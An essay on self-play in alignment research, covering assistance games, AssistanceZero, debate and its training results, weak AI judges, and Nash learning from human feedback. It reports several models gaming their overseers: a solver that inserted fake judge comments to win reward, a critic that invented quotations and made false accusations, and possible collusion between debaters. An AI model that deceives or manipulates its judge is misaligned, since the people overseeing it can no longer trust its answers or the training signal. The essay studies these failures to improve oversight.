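Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, and several of its methods use a trained player as a stand-in for an optimal or human one. An assistant that must infer a person's goal is playing a collaborative game with that person, so it needs a realistic model of them. Debate between AI systems and some kinds of preference learning are two-player zero-sum games, where self-play has better theoretical support. But the payoffs in those games come from a judge or a model of people's preferences, and a player can win by exploiting the judge's or model's mistakes.

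### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the goal. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person does. Let θ be the goal, π₁ the person's policy and π₂ the machine's. The person's actions can depend on θ, while the machine's can depend only on what it has seen so far. Both players want to maximise

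average over θ of *J*(π₁, π₂, θ),

where *J* is their average shared payoff. This is a collaborative game, so if self-play trained both sides, the copy in the person's seat could learn to signal the goal in a private code, such as tapping the table twice for tea. The machine would then misread a real person who had never learned the code.

Rohin Shah argued in 2019 that assistance games need research on coordination. Reinforcement learning struggled to learn a person's preferences and coordinate with the person at the same time, so most researchers had studied only preferences. Shah proposed also studying coordination alone, by telling the agent the true reward, as the Overcooked experiments did. He called his arguments after-the-fact rationalisations of that work, and thought its most likely benefit was that other researchers would discover problems in working with human partners sooner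 and fix them.

A commenter replied that the best strategy might be to learn nothing about people in advance and adapt to each partner during play. In theory, a learner that considers every possible partner and favours simple explanations makes only a limited number of mistakes. Shah doubted that the number would be small, and said that real systems would not be powerful enough to reason this way.

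The commenter then pointed out that a system that only adapts on the spot may never learn to distinguish people from the things around them. It might conclude that phone reception and wheels are features of humans, and its designers could not then rely on its concept of a human when telling it whose values to serve. Shah agreed that AI systems would eventually just interact well with their surroundings, but expected them to have a good concept of "human" by then.

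Adaptation works well when early mistakes do little harm, as in the 16-round code game, where the player lost only 3 points while learning the partner's code. A limit on the number of mistakes is less reassuring if one of them could be irreversible. Some evidence also suggests that current systems adapt poorly. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that language models matched or beat the best classical strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but adapted less well than people when the situation changed.

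### An assistant trained with a model of people

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) avoided private codes by first fixing a model of the person and then training the assistant as a best response to it. In their Minecraft game, the person sees a blueprint for one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and the assistant does not. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point whenever either one does so incorrectly.

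A standard reinforcement learning method produced assistants that built at most 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noisy rewards, since even a sensible guess about an unknown house often loses points. Their algorithm predicts the finished house and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search ahead, much as AlphaZero does. Its assistant built 27% of the house when working with the same model of a person.

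To choose that model, they recorded 18 building sessions by five people. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions. They then compared eight models, four of which appear below. The clone with search uses the method that Jacob and colleagues applied to chess and Diplomacy. Lower prediction error is better.

| Model of the person | Error in predicting people building alone | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
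|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The two models that only maximised reward produced the worst assistants, and clones with search produced the best. Treating the person as an optimal player therefore failed even though the person and the assistant had the same goal.

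Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in random order. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. This is good evidence that a few hours of recordings can be enough for a useful assistant in a simple building task. But the trial didn't include an assistant trained with a reward-maximising model of people, so the evidence comparing models of people comes only from simulated partners, several of which came from the same recordings.

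Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with a language model playing the user. The assistant's quality would then depend on how closely that model resembled real users, and a better training algorithm would not correct for differences between the two.

### Debate and the claim about optimal play

Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using self-play to train two agents that argue before a human judge. Each agent gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make telling the truth the best policy.

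They give an example in which the question is how many primes there are among the first million whole numbers, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. Alice states a total, then a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds she and Bob disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. If Bob always knows which half is wrong, Alice can win only by being honest.

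Irving and colleagues prove that when optimal players debate for enough turns, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the honest side can win with limited computation, and offers this to justify self-play. Both results show that a winning honest strategy exists, but neither shows that training will find it.

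A debater can be close to optimal at every step and still lose most debates to a liar. In each round of the prime example, a lying Alice can hide the error in one half and count the other correctly, so Bob catches the lie only if he chooses the half with the error in all 20 rounds. If he chooses correctly 99% of the time in each round, he catches 82% of lies, but at 90% he catches only 12%.

Irving and colleagues recognised that debaters need to be about equally strong, since otherwise the stronger one can tell lies that the other can't refute. Self-play makes them equal by using one network for both. But the two copies also share blind spots, just as both copies of KataGo misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones, so one debater may miss the errors the other makes.

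They also knew of no theory showing that self-play would converge stably. They describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one starts lying again and wins. The earlier guarantees for zero-sum games would help only if training followed one of the learning rules those guarantees cover.

Even perfect convergence would not make up for a bad judge. Suppose each agent chooses between an honest answer and a persuasive lie, and two agents who make the same choice each win half the time. Both agents do best to be honest if honesty beats lying in 60% of debates, but if lying wins 60%, both do best to lie, and better training makes them lie more reliably. The minimax theorem holds in both cases because it depends on the agents' chances of winning, regardless of whether their answers are true.

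Irving and colleagues tested debate with a judge that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. But the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules made these lies easier to defend because the players could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest player couldn't disprove an 8 by pointing to a blank space.

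### Debaters trained by self-play

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training language models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate also protects the judge from manipulation during training.

The researchers trained one model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both roles. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker, fixed model acts as judge, voting eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is *r*, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. In the comparison run, Alice learned from the judge's votes without Bob. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

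Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. Alice had learned to trick the judge, for example by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and Alice alone. Avoiding the later fall matters more than the extra two points, because on questions without known answers nobody can see when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

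These results depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually lead to this kind of exploitation unless designers restrict the players. They also describe work by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, although the solutions still became more accurate.

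Bob was not especially honest even with the limit. One version of the instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but Bob got more reward by attacking them and learned to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply nearly restored the accuracy seen with the stronger judge.

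In a further test of the claim that truth has the advantage, knowing the truth did not make it easy to defend, at least with this judge. Bob could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when given the answers, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling by pairing versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training. Both improved early and then levelled off, with no clear cycles. This is encouraging, but KataGo also improved during training and still had a serious weakness. Training a new opponent solely to beat the finished debater would be a harder test.

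### When the critic or the judge is too weak

Using a weaker judge makes sense only if the debate gives the judge something it couldn't work out alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming and logic problems and five pairs of models with no debate training. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

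A larger gap between the debaters and the judge does not always help, because the judge still has to follow the argument. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the overseen system is 400 rating points stronger than the overseer, and less often for stronger systems. It also warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. The game would then no longer be zero-sum in practice, so the argument from optimal play would not apply.

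Replacing the human judge with an AI model is another substitution. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (*p* = .028), but did not improve when a single adviser argued for one assigned answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not statistically significant.

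These AI judges started with far more correct answers than the people did, so they had less to gain. Even so, a debate format that helps people may not help an AI judge that replaces them, and one that works with an AI judge needs a separate test with people. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to win, so their human judges never faced the tactics Bob learned.

### Learning from preferences as a game

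The usual way to train a chatbot on human preferences is to ask people which of two responses they prefer, fit a model that gives each response a score, and train the chatbot to score highly. A single score can't represent preferences that go in a circle. Suppose a third of users rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

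Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a two-player game instead. Each player submits a response, and the payoff is the probability that a user prefers it to the other player's. The two players' payoffs add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. The players have the same options, so the value is 50%, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the circular example, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

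The game's structure supports self-play here, but training normally uses a model of people's preferences instead of asking people each time. If the model's predicted win rates were never wrong by more than 5 percentage points, the equilibrium policy would still win at least 45% of the time with real users. A low average error does not guarantee this, because training can steer the policy towards responses that the model overrates, as it can with an exploitable judge.

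A win rate of 50% can also leave many users dissatisfied. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, the equilibrium policy always gives A. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* considers a system that offers *k* responses and lets the user pick one. Drawing more responses from the equilibrium policy doesn't help, because they are all A and 40% of users still prefer a rival that always gives B. If users are split almost evenly, the system's guaranteed win rate stays close to 50% however many responses it offers.

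A policy that gives A 55% of the time and B 45% does much better with two responses. Against a rival that always gives B, it loses only if both its responses are A and the user prefers B, which happens 12% of the time. Against a rival that always gives A, it also loses about 12% of the time.

To find such policies in general, *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* uses a game with *k* + 1 players, in which each player submits one response and tries to have the user's favourite. Suppose all the players use the same equilibrium policy. By symmetry, each wins with probability 1/(*k* + 1). No player can do better by switching, so a rival wins at most 1/(*k* + 1) against *k* responses drawn from the policy. The *k* responses therefore win with probability at least

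1 − 1/(*k* + 1) = *k*/(*k* + 1).

This is two thirds for two responses and 90% for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general.

The guarantee holds even against an unfamiliar opponent, because one system supplies all *k* responses and so faces only one outside player. Self-play may not find the equilibrium of a game with more than two players, so *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* also recasts the problem as a two-player zero-sum game and gives a self-play method whose latest policy converges to the optimum. The method also covers an opponent that draws *l* independent responses from one policy, in which case the best guarantee becomes *k*/(*k* + *l*).

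All these guarantees concern which response people prefer. If most users prefer a flattering or mistaken answer, a policy that gives that answer can satisfy the guarantee exactly.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Researchers now also train language models by self-play in conversation games. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains models on games that include tricking an opponent into saying a secret word and trading resources that each player values differently. The word game is clearly competitive, but real traders can both gain from an exchange, so a model that learned to bargain with copies of itself may have picked up habits that suit only those copies.

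Evidence from existing language models suggests that unfamiliar partners are most likely to cause trouble in cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, pairing them with copies of themselves and with models from other developers. The models became alike in competition but not in cooperation. This fits the theory, although the experiment studied general-purpose models, not agents trained by self-play on these games.

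People also negotiate differently from the models. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studthe conquest game in which players make private, non-binding deals while pursuing secret goals. People preferred simpler deals than the models did and kept them less reliably. They accepted 56.3% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the models. A model trained only with other models would therefore adapt to partners who accept deals more readily and keep them more reliably than people do.

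O'Neill and colleagues also used the differences to write new instructions for the models, which raised win rates from 22.2% to 32.7% without further training.
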